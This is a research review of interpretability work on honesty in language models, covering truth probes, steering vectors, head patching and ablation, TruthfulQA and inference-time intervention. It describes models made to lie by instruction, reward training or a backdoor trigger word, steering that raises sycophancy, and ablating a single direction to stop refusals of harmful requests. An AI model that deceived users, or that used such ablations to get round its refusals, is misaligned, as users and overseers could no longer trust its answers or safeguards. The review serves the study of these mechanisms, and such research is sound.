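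One study tested truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned models from different developers, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The truthfulness data came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But the difference of means was better for steering: with side effects held equal, the best truthfulness probe shifted the margin between the true answer and the best false one only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. In comparisons at ten depths in each model, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best probes were in 59 of 60 cases.

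How much worse a probe steers than the difference of means depends on the concept. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well. For truthfulness, the directions and the test questions both came from TruthfulQA, so it is unclear how far the steering effect extends to other questions.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC. The transferred difference-of-means directions kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect, and in 11 of 12 cases they kept a smaller share than the probe did. Some of that loss may come from the maps. Even so, similar probe results in several models are weak evidence that the same intervention will work in all of them.

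In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio compared methods for detecting and steering deception, sycophancy and awareness that a situation has high stakes in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression detected the behaviour best on new kinds of data, and the difference of means steered best. For sycophancy, a difference of means at the last token detected the behaviour best, with an AUROC of 0.879 on arithmetic questions, and a form of logistic regression that learns how much weight to give each token steered best.

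Bajwa and Poesio attribute much of the reversal to their data. Sycophantic and candid replies followed the same template and differed mainly in the final word, which either repeated the user's answer or corrected it. They steered with a difference of means averaged over the whole reply, which diluted the contribution of that word. They never steered with the last-token version, which had performed best at detection. The reversal may come from the choice of tokens, so it is weak evidence that sycophancy works differently inside the model.

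Their results also expose a weakness in the NIE, which measures how the model judges somebody else's conduct, not how the model itself behaves. To measure the effect of steering, they computed the NIE from the model's probabilities of answering YES and NO to a question about a dialogue, such as whether the assistant was deceptive. They also steered the model while it wrote a reply, and had another language model score the reply from 1 to 10 for the behaviour.

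The two measures often gave different results. In role-play scenarios, adding the deception direction at twice the normal gap between honest and deceptive activations produced an NIE of 0.35, but the judged deceptiveness of the model's replies stayed within 1.3 points of its starting value of 6.7 at every strength tested. On the scenario set that includes the T-shirt salesperson, a difference-of-means probe separated honest from deceptive answers with an AUROC of 0.992, but steering along the same kind of direction at the same strength produced an NIE of 0.046, and again the replies barely changed.

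Pushing along the direction changed the replies in some tests. On high-stakes prompts of the same kind as the training data, adding the difference of means at twice the normal gap raised the judged score from 4.08 to 7.54, and the NIE also rose. On real conversations the NIE rose again, but the judged scores barely moved. The largest change was in sycophancy. On arithmetic questions, adding the difference of means once raised the judged score from about 1 to 9.42, but the NIE fell to −0.92 and the coherence score was only 4.17, compared with 9.21 at half the strength. Each score is an average over 24 replies from a judge that nobody checked against human ratings, so the size of the jump is uncertain. But a researcher who measured only the NIE would have concluded that the push made the model detect less sycophancy, and missed that its replies had become far more sycophantic.

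### Attempts to make a model lie, or stop lying, by steering

The deception direction in that experiment separates honest from deceptive contexts, so it is a candidate for the decision to lie. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tested a similar candidate more directly. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B answered the same factual questions twice, first honestly and then falsely under a role-play instruction. Nyoma averaged the difference between the two sets of activations. If this vector were sufficient for lying, adding it to an honest run should produce a lie, and subtracting it from a lying run should restore the truth.

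Pushing along the vector did not make the model give a specific, plausible false answer on any of Nyoma's eight test facts, at any layer or strength. Moderate pushes made the model say it wasn't sure. Nyoma had first counted a success whenever the correct word disappeared from the answer. That happened on all eight facts, but the answers were mostly nonsense, such as "Snowfall" in place of Everest. Subtracting the vector from lying runs restored the truth in 0 of 8 cases.

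Nyoma concludes that deception in these models can be detected but not controlled by steering, and contrasts the failed steering with an average AUROC of 0.93 for probes transferred between three model families. This contrast is weaker than it looks because the probes used logistic regression on the activations' similarities to 48 reference prompts, so the 0.93 does not measure how well the failed steering vector detects deception. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match the length of the lying ones, transfer to and from one of the three families collapsed or reversed. Part of the AUROC may therefore reflect prompt length.

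Eight trials also rule out little, because a push that worked 31% of the time would still fail eight times in a row in about one in 20 such experiments. A vector from role-play prompts may also encode fiction as much as lying, which would explain the strange answers, although a vector from a bluffing game did no better. Steering had a modest effect in a different setting, where Nyoma trained a small GPT-2 model to answer wrongly whenever a trigger word appeared. Steering the model towards honesty raised its correct answers from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20, averaged over three training runs.

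*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used far more trials. The instructions give a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Some models learned to deceive rivals from rewards, and others followed an instruction to do so. On ally trials, the true bit always matches the answer the model should give, so a probe needs to be fitted on both kinds of trial to distinguish them. For a version of Gemma-2-9B that learned from rewards to lie to every rival, the AUROC on rival trials was 0.006 for a probe fitted only on ally trials and 1.000 for one fitted on both kinds.

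Jayabahu then steered along the mixed direction during rival trials and counted truthful answers. At small doses, up to 8.6% of the typical length of an activation, the rate of truthful answers did not change consistently with dose. In the reward-trained Gemma, the rate was zero before steering, so steering could only have raised it, and it stayed at zero. The instructed Gemma started at about 20% and stayed between 21.4% and 22.6%.

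Larger pushes had a weak effect in some models and no effect in one. With pushes of up to 1.37 times the typical activation length, the instructed model's rate of truthful answers on trials where the bit was 1 ranged from 36.5% to 52.4%. The reward-trained Gemma still gave at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000. A reward-trained Qwen2.5-14B reached 56.9% on trials where the bit was 1, but only when the push was 2.18 times as long as a typical activation.

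The ally-only direction failed as a truth probe but had the stronger effect on answers. In the instructed Gemma, pushing along it raised the share of truthful answers on trials where the bit was 1 from 16.1% to 92.9%. In the reward-trained Qwen, it reached 100% at half the dose that the mixed direction needed to reach 56.9%.

None of these pushes made the models honest. Jayabahu added the same vector on every trial. In the instructed Gemma, for example, the mixed direction never produced a truthful answer when the bit was 0. A push towards 1 makes the answer 1 more common, which is truthful when the bit is 1 and false when it is 0. This would happen whether the vector changed the model's record of the bit or only made it prefer the answer 1. At an earlier layer and the largest doses, the answer was always the same, so it was truthful on 100% of trials for one value of the bit and 0% for the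 other.

Jayabahu does not decide between the two explanations, but the sign of the effect suggests that the vector acted on the answer. For a rival, d is −1, so a model that recorded the bit and then reversed it should answer 0 more often when a push raises the recorded bit. The instructed Gemma answered 1 more often. However, the push was applied at layer 32 of 42, and the model may already have reversed the bit by then, so the push could have come too late to affect the register.

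### What a flipped answer shows

If pushing along a truth direction flips the model's answer, the layers after the push respond to the added vector at that strength. The model may still not use that direction when nobody intervenes, because an added vector can change the answer by a route that ordinary text never activates.

Suppose an activation has two entries, h₁ and h₂, and both are +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The model answers TRUE when this score is positive:

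score = h₂ + 4 · max(0, h₁ − 2)

On ordinary text h₁ never exceeds 1, so the second term is zero and every answer depends on h₂. A probe on h₁ is still right every time. If a researcher who has found only h₁ adds 4 to it while the model reads a false statement, h₁ rises from −1 to 3, the score becomes −1 + 4 = 3, and the answer flips to TRUE. The intervention changes the answer even though the model never uses h₁ to answer on ordinary text.

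Limiting the size of the push is one protection against misleading flips. The normal gap between true and false statements on h₁ is 2, and adding 2 would leave the score at −1 and the answer unchanged. Marks and Tegmark scaled their vector to this gap, which makes their flips more informative than flips from pushes longer than the activation. But they added the vector at several layers, and the residual stream carries every addition forward, so the total could exceed one gap. Bajwa and Poesio added a vector of up to twice the gap at each of five neighbouring layers, and the text often became incoherent at that strength.

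Patching is another protection, because it uses activations that the model produced itself. In the Toronto and Chicago experiment, patching at the positions where Marks and Tegmark later pushed shifted the label, so information at those positions affects the label in ordinary runs. But patching cannshow that the truth direction was the part that mattered. In the example with h₁ and h₂, removing h₁ during ordinary runs would show that the model doesn't use that route, because every answer would stay the same.

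## Whether the behaviour stops when the mechanism is removed (necessity)

Steering can change an answer through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. To test whether a candidate mechanism is necessary, a researcher removes it, leaves the rest of the model running, and checks whether the behaviour stops.

The expected result depends on which part of the honesty mechanism the researcher removes. Removing the register leaves the model unable to distinguish true statements from false ones, so its accuracy should fall to chance whether the prompt asks for the truth or for lies. If the researcher instead removes the signal that makes the model lie, the model should tell the truth even when prompted to lie.

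The second prediction assumes that honesty is the absence of a signal. If the answer is t × (1 − 2l), where l is 1 when the model lies and 0 when it is honest, setting l to 0 makes every answer honest. But if the answer is t × d, with d at +1 or −1 as before, setting d to 0 leaves the model with no preference for either label. So a part of the model may control honesty even if removing it leaves the model unable to answer.

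### What each kind of removal takes out

Directional ablation removes one dimension out of thousands. Researchers often apply it at every layer and token, because a later layer could otherwise write the same signal back.

Zeroing an attention head's output removes more than its truth signal. Suppose a head writes (3, 1) for true statements and (3, −1) for false ones. Zeroing replaces both with (0, 0), which removes the constant 3 along with the truth signal, and later layers that have always received a 3 may malfunction without it. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts gives (3, 0) for both, which removes only the part that varies. A researcher can also insert the head's output from an unrelated prompt. The head does produce that value in normal use, but the value carries some of the other prompt's content, so a single replacement gives a noisy result.

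Concept erasure removes information about a concept from a model's activations without starting from a candidate direction or head. The best-known method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), by Belrose and colleagues, makes the smallest change to activations that prevents linear classifiers from predicting the concept. Applied to truth, it removes all the information a linear classifier could use at the chosen layers and tokens, but information that only a nonlinear function could read may remain.

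Patching activations from an honest run into a lying run is a weaker test of necessity, because it both removes what the lying run computed and inserts what the honest run computed. If the model then tells the truth, either change could be responsible. If it still lies, the overwritten values were not necessary for the lie.

### Refusal as a comparison

Necessity results for refusal cover more models than those for honesty. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed directions by subtracting the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones. Ablating one of these directions largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

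The procedure produced a candidate vector for each layer at each of several token positions. Arditi and colleagues kept the vector that worked best in both tests on validation prompts and otherwise changed the model little. Their result shows each model has a direction that passes both tests, but other directions might pass too. If a model refuses only when its activations are high along both of two directions, removing either one stops refusal, and a researcher who found only one would correctly call it necessary.

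A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a different direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, such as refusals on safety grounds and refusals of unclear requests. The safety-related directions were closest together. Steering along any of the directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones, which by itself would suggest one mechanism, but ablation showed that several refusal components remained. The paper used sparse autoencoders to trace this pattern to a core of features that all the categories share, plus features specific to each category that shape the style of the refusal.

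*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises two further findings. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of refusal directions, in which any positive combination of a few vectors can mediate refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for whether a request is harmful and whether the model refuses it. Under some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), a model may still represent the request as harmful while complying with it. The two directions parallel the distinction in honesty between registering that a statement is false and deciding whether to say it.

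Different directions don't always mean different mechanisms, though. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how refusal steering works inside three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They treated each model as a network of connected components and estimated how much of the steering effect passed through each connection. They then steered the model while holding all but the most important connections at their unsteered values. About 10% of the connections reproduced 85% of the effect, and the remaining connections on their own reproduced almost none.

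Refusal vectors that point in quite different directions can act through largely the same connections. Cheng and colleagues compared vectors found by three methods in two of the models. The vectors had cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones, but the sets of connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90% or more. The set found with one vector also reproduced the effects of the others.

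They also found that steering mostly changes what attention heads copy between tokens, not which tokens they attend to. Freezing every head's attention pattern at its unsteered values reduced performance by only 8.83%. These results describe how a model responds to an added vector, and an unsteered model might refuse through a different mechanism.

### Removing the heads that carry an instruction to lie

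The honesty experiments closest to a removal test concern instructed lying. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) tested LLaMA-2-70b-chat on easy true-or-false statements from six subjects. It used only statements that a smaller version of the model had judged correctly with a probability above 0.85, so wrong answers were unlikely to come from ignorance. With the best prompts, the model answered over 95% of questions correctly when asked to be honest and often under 5% when asked to lie. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model was systematically choosing the wrong answer when it lied.

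Campbell and colleagues copied head activations from honest runs into lying runs over the last 25 tokens of the prompt. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. To find which heads in those layers mattered, they left each one out of the patch in turn, using 50 statements and one pair of prompts. Only 46 heads, or 0.9% of all heads in the model, lowered accuracy when left out. Patching those 46 alone raised accuracy on scientific facts to 83%, which was better than patching all the heads in the five layers, possibly because some of the others make the honest answer less likely.

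The table shows how well the result held for other subjects and other wordings of the instruction to lie. Without the patch, accuracy under these four instructions ranged from 0.8% to 30.2%.

| Instruction to the model | Facts | Cities | Companies | Animals | Inventions | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no patch | 96.2% | 83.9% | 98.4% | 89.8% | 81.1% | 64.7% |
| Be a deceitful AI (used to find the heads), patched | 83.0% | 68.8% | 72.1% | 63.5% | 40.2% | 46.0% |
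| Answer in a lying manner, patched | 88.1% | 73.2% | 88.4% | 71.5% | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| Answer in a deceptive manner, patched | 88.7% | 75.9% | 97.7% | 76.6% | 61.4% | 54.0% |
| Answer in an inaccurate manner, patched | 44.0% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 39.4% | 35.4% | 36.0% |

The patch worked well on subjects not used to choose the heads, and it worked even better on two new wordings than on the original one. It did much worse with an instruction to give inaccurate answers. With that wording, the model still answered wrongly about 70% of the time on statements about companies, even after the patch overwrote the output of all 46 heads in the lying run. So the heads' own output was not necessary for lying under that instruction, and the parts that matter may vary with phrasing, even within instructed lying on one question format.

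Patching in the reverse direction, from lying runs into honest ones, also gave mixed results. With activations from the deceitful-AI prompt, accuracy on companies fell from 98.4% to 9.3%. With activations from the prompt asking for deceptive answers, it fell only to 95.3%. So under one wording, patching the same 46 heads can be enough to restore true answers but not to produce lies.

Campbell and colleagues also tested removal directly. They used an oracle version of LEACE, which has access to the correct labels, to erase as much truth information as possible from the last 15 tokens of honest and lying prompts, five layers at a time. For most ranges of layers, this made no noticeable difference to accuracy. Erasure at layers 19 to 23 and 25 to 29 had the largest effect, which supports the view that the model uses truth information there. The lack of effect at other layers is harder to interpret,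 because truth information remained on earlier tokens and later attention heads could still copy it forward.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, removed heads outright. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reported consistent findings in a Qwen model of similar size. For each component u, they set its activation to zero and measured how likely the model was to tell the truth under an instruction to lie. They chose the component that maximises

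E[ p(truthful answer | do(act(u) = 0), x) ]

where E is the average over prompts x that normally produce lies.

Chat models process a few marker tokens between the user's question and their own reply, and the lie takes shape there, before the first word of the reply. When the prompt told the model to lie about the capital of Australia, the intermediate activations at these markers already pointed to wrong answers such as Sydney and Melbourne. Huan and colleagues zeroed or blocked parts of the computation at these tokens and averaged the results over 200 examples. The markers collect information about the subject of the question around layer 10 and the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12, and the last token receives the result at about layer 13. Blocking any of these steps disrupted the lie. The same interventions on truthful prompts did not show this pattern.

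Huan and colleagues then chose heads greedily to reduce lying as much as possible. They used questions that the model answered wrongly less than 10% of the time by default and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. When the model was told to lie, zeroing 12 of its 1,024 heads reduced its rate of wrong answers to the default rate. Any wrong answer counted as a lie, so nonsense would not have counted as honest. The effect also appeared in longer replies. When told to make up an answer about who Jeff Bezos is, the intact model described a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads zeroed it described the founder of Amazon.

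This is good evidence that a small group of heads is necessary for instructed lying in that model, but it is less clear what those heads do. If they carry instructions of any sort from the prompt to the reply, zeroing them would make the model answer as usual instead of lying, and might also stop it from following an instruction to answer in French. The result doesn't distinguish a mechanism for lying from one for following instructions, and only the first would be expected to matter when nobody has told the model to lie.

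The evidence from more models is less direct. *Interpretability of LLM Deception* studied 20 conversational models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using one procedure to make all of them knowingly state falsehoods. It found three successive stages in how the models' activations changed across layers, and the development of the third stage predicted whether a model could lie. Patching located a sparse set of layers and heads responsible for lying, always within the third stage, and steering effectively reduced lying only at those layers. This pattern held across four model families, which is relevant to the claim that language models in general share a mechanism. But patching and steering replace or add signals, so they don't establish that lying fails when the heads are removed. The results also don't extend to sycophancy, or to confabulation, where the removal experiments target neurons.

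### Beliefs adopted with a persona

A model can also affirm falsehoods because it is playing someone who believes them. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to play a European scholar living in 1500. The models then affirmed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Truth-probe readings for these statements also shifted towards "true".

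Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%, though it should have undone most of the effect if the answers depended on those directions. For example, if the persona raised the share of affirmed falsehoods from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would lower that share only to about 57%. Ghosh also fitted a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The results were similar when models wrote full sentences and when Ghosh used LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute.

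The persona evidently changes the probe's reading and the model's answer by largely separate routes, which weakens probe evidence about what a model in character believes. *When role playing do models believe what they say* used truth probes and behavioural tests to study such beliefs. It mainly compared statements the historical figure would have believed with statements the figure would have rejected, all of them false today. This controls for present-day truth, so a gap in the probe's readings would show that the probe responds to the persona. But Ghosh's result suggests that the gap could appear even if the model's answers did not depend on what the probe reads.

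The persona result is evidence against a general honesty mechanism in which one linear truth direction determines every answer. It does not rule out other versions, because the tests covered only linear probes. Ghosh is fairly confident that the persona effect occurs in at least four model families but less certain about the mechanism. As with instructed lying, a model playing a character may be complying with the user rather than deceiving anyone.

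### When another component takes over

Removing a component can have little effect on a behaviour even when that component was producing it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much every other layer contributed directly to the score of the model's preferred next token.

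When McGrath and colleagues knocked out one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, lowered it less. Around the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which researchers had suspected of causing this kind of repair. They warn against concluding that a component is unimportant because removing it does little.

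Suppose a model uses two heads, A and B, to label a true statement, and answers TRUE if their contributions add up to more than zero. Normally A contributes 2 and B contributes nothing, but when A's signal is missing, B supplies 70% of it.

| Removed | A contributes | B contributes | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 | 2 | TRUE |
| A | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | TRUE |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | TRUE |
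| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | No preference |

Removing either head alone leaves the answer unchanged, so a researcher who tested one head at a time would conclude that neither was necessary. Removing both shows that the answer needs at least one of them. Removing A while holding B at its normal value of 0 reduces the total signal from 2 to 0, so A supplied all of it in the intact model.

Either self-repair or a second, independent mechanism could explain why the heads in Pandey's 70-billion-parameter models were not uniquely necessary. Self-repair is less of a concern for Huan and colleagues' result. Their search removed heads together, so if a spare head had compensated and kept the model lying, the search could have picked that head next.

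Ghosh's small reductions might also reflect self-repair, but ordinary self-repair does not seem to be the whole explanation. If the persona's effect had run entirely through the truth directions and the model had restored 70% of it, removing those directions should still have cut the effect by roughly 30%, more than twice the largest reduction Ghosh found. The comparison is rough, because McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers during factual recall and measured token scores, while Ghosh removed directions and measured answers.

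### When the removal itself changes the answer

The opposite error is to find an effect when the model doesn't use the direction at all. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion in subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies within a chosen subspace, sometimes a single direction. The patch can take effect through a pathway that stays inactive on ordinary inputs.

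In a simple case, an activation has three entries, (a, b, c), which are (1, 0, 0.3) for true statements and (−1, 0, −0.3) for false ones. The model answers TRUE when b + c is positive. Its answers depend entirely on c, because b is always 0 and a doesn't affect the output. A researcher then tests the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the unused entry a with the dormant entry b.

Patching along v from a true statement into a false one adds (1, 1, 0) to the activation, which becomes (0, 1, −0.3). The sum b + c is then 0.7, so the answer flips to TRUE. Ablating v makes every answer wrong, which also seems to show that v matters. A true statement becomes (0.5, −0.5, 0.3), with a sum of −0.2, so the model answers FALSE. A false statement becomes (−0.5, 0.5, −0.3), with a sum of 0.2, so the model answers TRUE. v therefore passes tests for both sufficiency and necessity, even though it plays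 no part in the model's ordinary answers.

Keeping the intervention small does not prevent this illusion, because the patch along v inserts a value that v takes in ordinary runs. A better check is to remove a larger subspace that contains v. Setting both a and b to 0 removes everything that ablating v removes, yet it leaves c alone and changes no answers. Removing a larger piece that contains a real mechanism should not have less effect than removing the mechanism alone. The check isn't conclusive, because the illusion can also affect subspaces with more dimensions.

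How a researcher found the direction also matters. A difference of means gives no weight to b, because b has the same average for true and false statements. A search that adjusts a direction to maximize its effect would put weight on b. The cones of refusal directions came from a gradient-based search of this general kind, so they are more exposed to this error than the single directions that Arditi and colleagues chose from differences of means.

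## Inference-time intervention and its transfer beyond TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention (ITI) in 2023. It steers a model towards truthful answers by shifting the outputs of a few dozen attention heads. They developed and tested it on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Many later steering papers use ITI as a baseline, TruthfulQA as a benchmark, or both.

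### How the method works

Li and colleagues used LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 1,024 attention heads, and 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, each labelled true or false. For every head, they recorded the output at the last token of each pair and trained a probe on four-fifths of the pairs to predict the label. On the remaining fifth, many probes did no better than guessing, but the best, on a head in layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time.

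They ranked the heads by probe accuracy and kept the top K. For each of these heads they chose a direction θ_k of length one and computed σ_k, the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. While the model writes an answer, the method shifts each chosen head's output by α standard deviations at every new token:

x_{l+1} = x_l + Σ_k Q_k (Att_k(P_k x_l) + α σ_k θ_k)

This is the earlier formula for attention heads with one extra term, α σ_k θ_k, which is zero for every head outside the top K. The extra term is the same for every question, so adding one fixed vector to each affected layer has the same effect. The values K = 48 and α = 15 were chosen after trying a range of values on 10% of the benchmark's questions.

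ITI's push of 15 standard deviations is at least seven times the normal gap between a head's average activations for true and false answers, if both sets of activations follow bell curves of equal width. Even at the best head, where probe accuracy was 83.3%, the averages would be only about two standard deviations apart. Marks and Tegmark scaled their vector to a single gap, so ITI is more exposed to the misleading flips that oversized pushes can cause. However, each head is a small part of the model, and pushing the same heads 20 standard deviations along random directions barely changed the results.

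### Results on TruthfulQA

The main score on TruthfulQA multiplies the percentage of answers that are true by the percentage that are informative. Without the second, a model could score 100% by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Li and colleagues used one fine-tuned GPT-3 model to judge truth and another to judge informativeness. They also reported a multiple-choice score, which counts a question as correct if the model gives a true answer a higher probability than any false one.

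The table gives scores before and after steering for LLaMA-7B and for Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of it that other developers trained to follow instructions. Dividing the main score by the truth score gives the share of informative answers.

| Model | True | Informative | True × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 45.1% | 97% → 94% | 30.5% → 42.3% | 25.7% → 28.8% |
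| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 99% → 98% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 93% → 84% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

The gains in written answers are large, particularly for Alpaca, whose score doubled. But prompting did better than steering with the same small amount of data. Putting 5% of the benchmark's questions and answers into LLaMA-7B's prompt raised its main score to 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for ITI fitted on 5% of the questions. Using both gave 51.4%.

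LLaMA-7B's score depended on the steering direction. It was 42.3% with the difference of means, 34.8% with the probe's weights, 33.4% with a direction from Burns and colleagues' unsupervised method, and 31.2% with a random direction, compared with 30.5% without steering. Each direction had its own best α, so a poorly chosen intervention strength does not explain the probe's lower score. Li and colleagues attribute it to the tilt that Marks and Tegmark also describe, in which a probe's weights point away from the difference of means.

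As the intervention strength α increased, the model gave more true answers but fewer informative ones. It replied "I have no comment" to more questions, and the main score rose and then fell. A variant of the method that picked individual numbers from the heads' outputs, instead of whole heads, made 55.3% of answers true, ten points more than ITI. But only about 71% of its answers were informative, so its main score was lower, at 39.2%.

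### Transfer to other question sets

Li and colleagues then applied the vectors and settings from TruthfulQA to three other benchmarks without refitting. Natural Questions contains real Google queries, TriviaQA contains questions written by trivia enthusiasts, and MMLU contains exam questions from 57 subjects. All three tests used multiple choice, so the fair comparison is with the multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA.

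| Benchmark | Unsteered | Steered | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 25.7% | 28.8% | 3.1 |
| Natural Questions | 46.6% | 51.3% | 4.7 |
| TriviaQA | 89.6% | 91.1% | 1.5 |
| MMLU | 35.71% | 40.16% | 4.45 |

Two of the three new benchmarks showed larger gains than TruthfulQA. The transfer looks weak only when compared with the 11.8-point rise in the score for written answers, which is a different measure. This evidence suggests that the vectors are useful beyond the misconceptions they came from.

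However, the tests on the new benchmarks had no random-direction control, and the model ranked given answers instead of writing its own. A steered model might rank the right answer to a trivia question first and still reply "I have no comment" when asked to write one. The false options could also have affected the results. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the true answers came from the dataset and GPT-4 wrote plausible false ones, so the two may differ in style as well as in truth.

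### Honesty, knowledge or caution

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as superstitions, conspiracies and stereotypes. Li and colleagues stress that it covers only one aspect of truthfulness, avoiding common human misconceptions. Many of its correct answers deny what the question assumes. For example, the reference answer to "What happens if you smash a mirror?" is that nothing in particular happens. A vector that made a model more inclined to deny or hedge would therefore raise the model's score, even if the model got no better at distinguishing truth from falsehood.

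Some of the improved answers fit this explanation. When asked which dessert all humans agree is the healthiest and most delicious, the unsteered LLaMA-7B named chocolate, and the steered model replied "I have no comment". When asked which cities get more rain than Seattle, the unsteered model named New York and Miami and gave rainfall figures, some of which may have been wrong. The steered model gave only Seattle's rainfall. Li and colleagues list both as changes from false to true. Other changes are real corrections. For example, the unsteered model said that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and the steered model said that the pieces will break. Steering also turned a few true answers false.

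The benchmark's standard prompt also encourages caution by warning the model against common myths and telling it to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain. Li and colleagues found the directions without this prompt but used it in testing, so steering may partly have strengthened the model's response to the prompt's instructions. Admitting ignorance is honest in the wider sense that includes self-knowledge, but a model that says "I have no comment" about something it knows is only being less helpful.

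ITI can change which of its available answers a model gives, and the transfer to trivia and exam questions fits that explanation of the gain. The gain is unlikely to come from new knowledge, because ITI adds the same vectors whatever the question, and a fixed vector can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions.

Whether the gain counts as honesty depends on how one identifies the model's beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* defines a model's belief as its consistent answer to neutral questions. TruthfulQA's questions are neutral because nothing in them rewards a falsehood, so a model that consistently repeats a myth there is mistaken rather than lying. On that definition, steering changed the model's beliefs and did not stop it from lying. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that a probe on LLaMA-7B was about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's written answers,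 and they read this as a gap between what the model knows and what it says. But the probe judged answers that were already written, while the model had to produce its own. People also find it easier to recognise a right answer than to come up with one, and that difference is not usually considered dishonesty.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, point out a further problem with the multiple-choice form. It compares the probabilities of fixed sentences, all of which the model may almost never write. A model can rank the true one first and still write something false. Conversely, when Li and colleagues fitted ITI on 5% of the questions, LLaMA-7B's score for written answers rose by 13 points while its multiple-choice score went from 25.7% to 25.9%. A general move towards the truth should have raised both.

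### Later methods

Much of the later work on steering for truthfulness relies on TruthfulQA. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, start from the difference between a concept's average activation and the average over all concepts, and remove the parts along which the other concepts vary more. This raised the true × informative score from 51.8% to 80.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 79.5% to 92.2% for Gemma-2-9B. They tuned the method on TruthfulQA questions, and their other three tests covered writing about given concepts, personality traits and emotions, so the results don't show whether the models became more truthful outside TruthfulQA.

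Gemma scored 79.5% without steering, which also means the benchmark now leaves little room for improvement. Vicuna scored 74.0% with steering, but the judges were different, so the two scores are only roughly comparable. Gemma's score may reflect better training, more cautious answers or earlier exposure to the questions, which have been public since 2021.

In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test transfer to TruthfulQA rather than from it. They trained a separate network to edit a model's activations to match a written description, such as "Be helpful". The roughly 270,000 training examples came from other datasets, though TruthfulQA is still a test about misconceptions.

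Outside TruthfulQA, researchers have mostly tested ITI on reasoning problems. One such paper, *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), introduces a method called DynaSteer and tests whether a model's activations partway through a solution predict whether the final answer will be right. The method stops at the end of a sentence where the model is unsure how to continue and lets the model finish the solution ten times. It labels the sentence true if all ten answers are correct and false if all ten are wrong, and it discards mixed cases.

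Probes that read activations at arbitrary tokens were right about 55% of the time, and probes at the ends of sentences about 69%. When Wang and colleagues sorted the activations into groups and fitted a probe to each, accuracy rose to about 78%. The differences between true and false activations also formed separate clusters when plotted in two dimensions. They concluded that the truth signal varies with the kind of reasoning, rather than being "a universal global direction". DynaSteer therefore keeps a separate vector for each group. When a new sentence has high uncertainty, it discards the sentence, pushes the activations along a weighted sum of the vectors and has the model rewrite it.

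Separate clusters can still share a direction. Suppose the difference between true and false activations is (1, 2) for algebra steps and (1, −2) for arithmetic steps. These form two well-separated clusters, but the first entry is 1 in both, so a single push along (1, 0) moves both kinds of step towards true. A more direct test is to compare steering with separate vectors against steering with one, and separate vectors had only a small advantage. On 500 competition maths problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 72.8% with one group, 74.8% with five (ten more problems) and 72.4% with eight. Five groups also beat one on the other four test sets, by 1.1 to 2.5 points, so the effect is probably real but modest.

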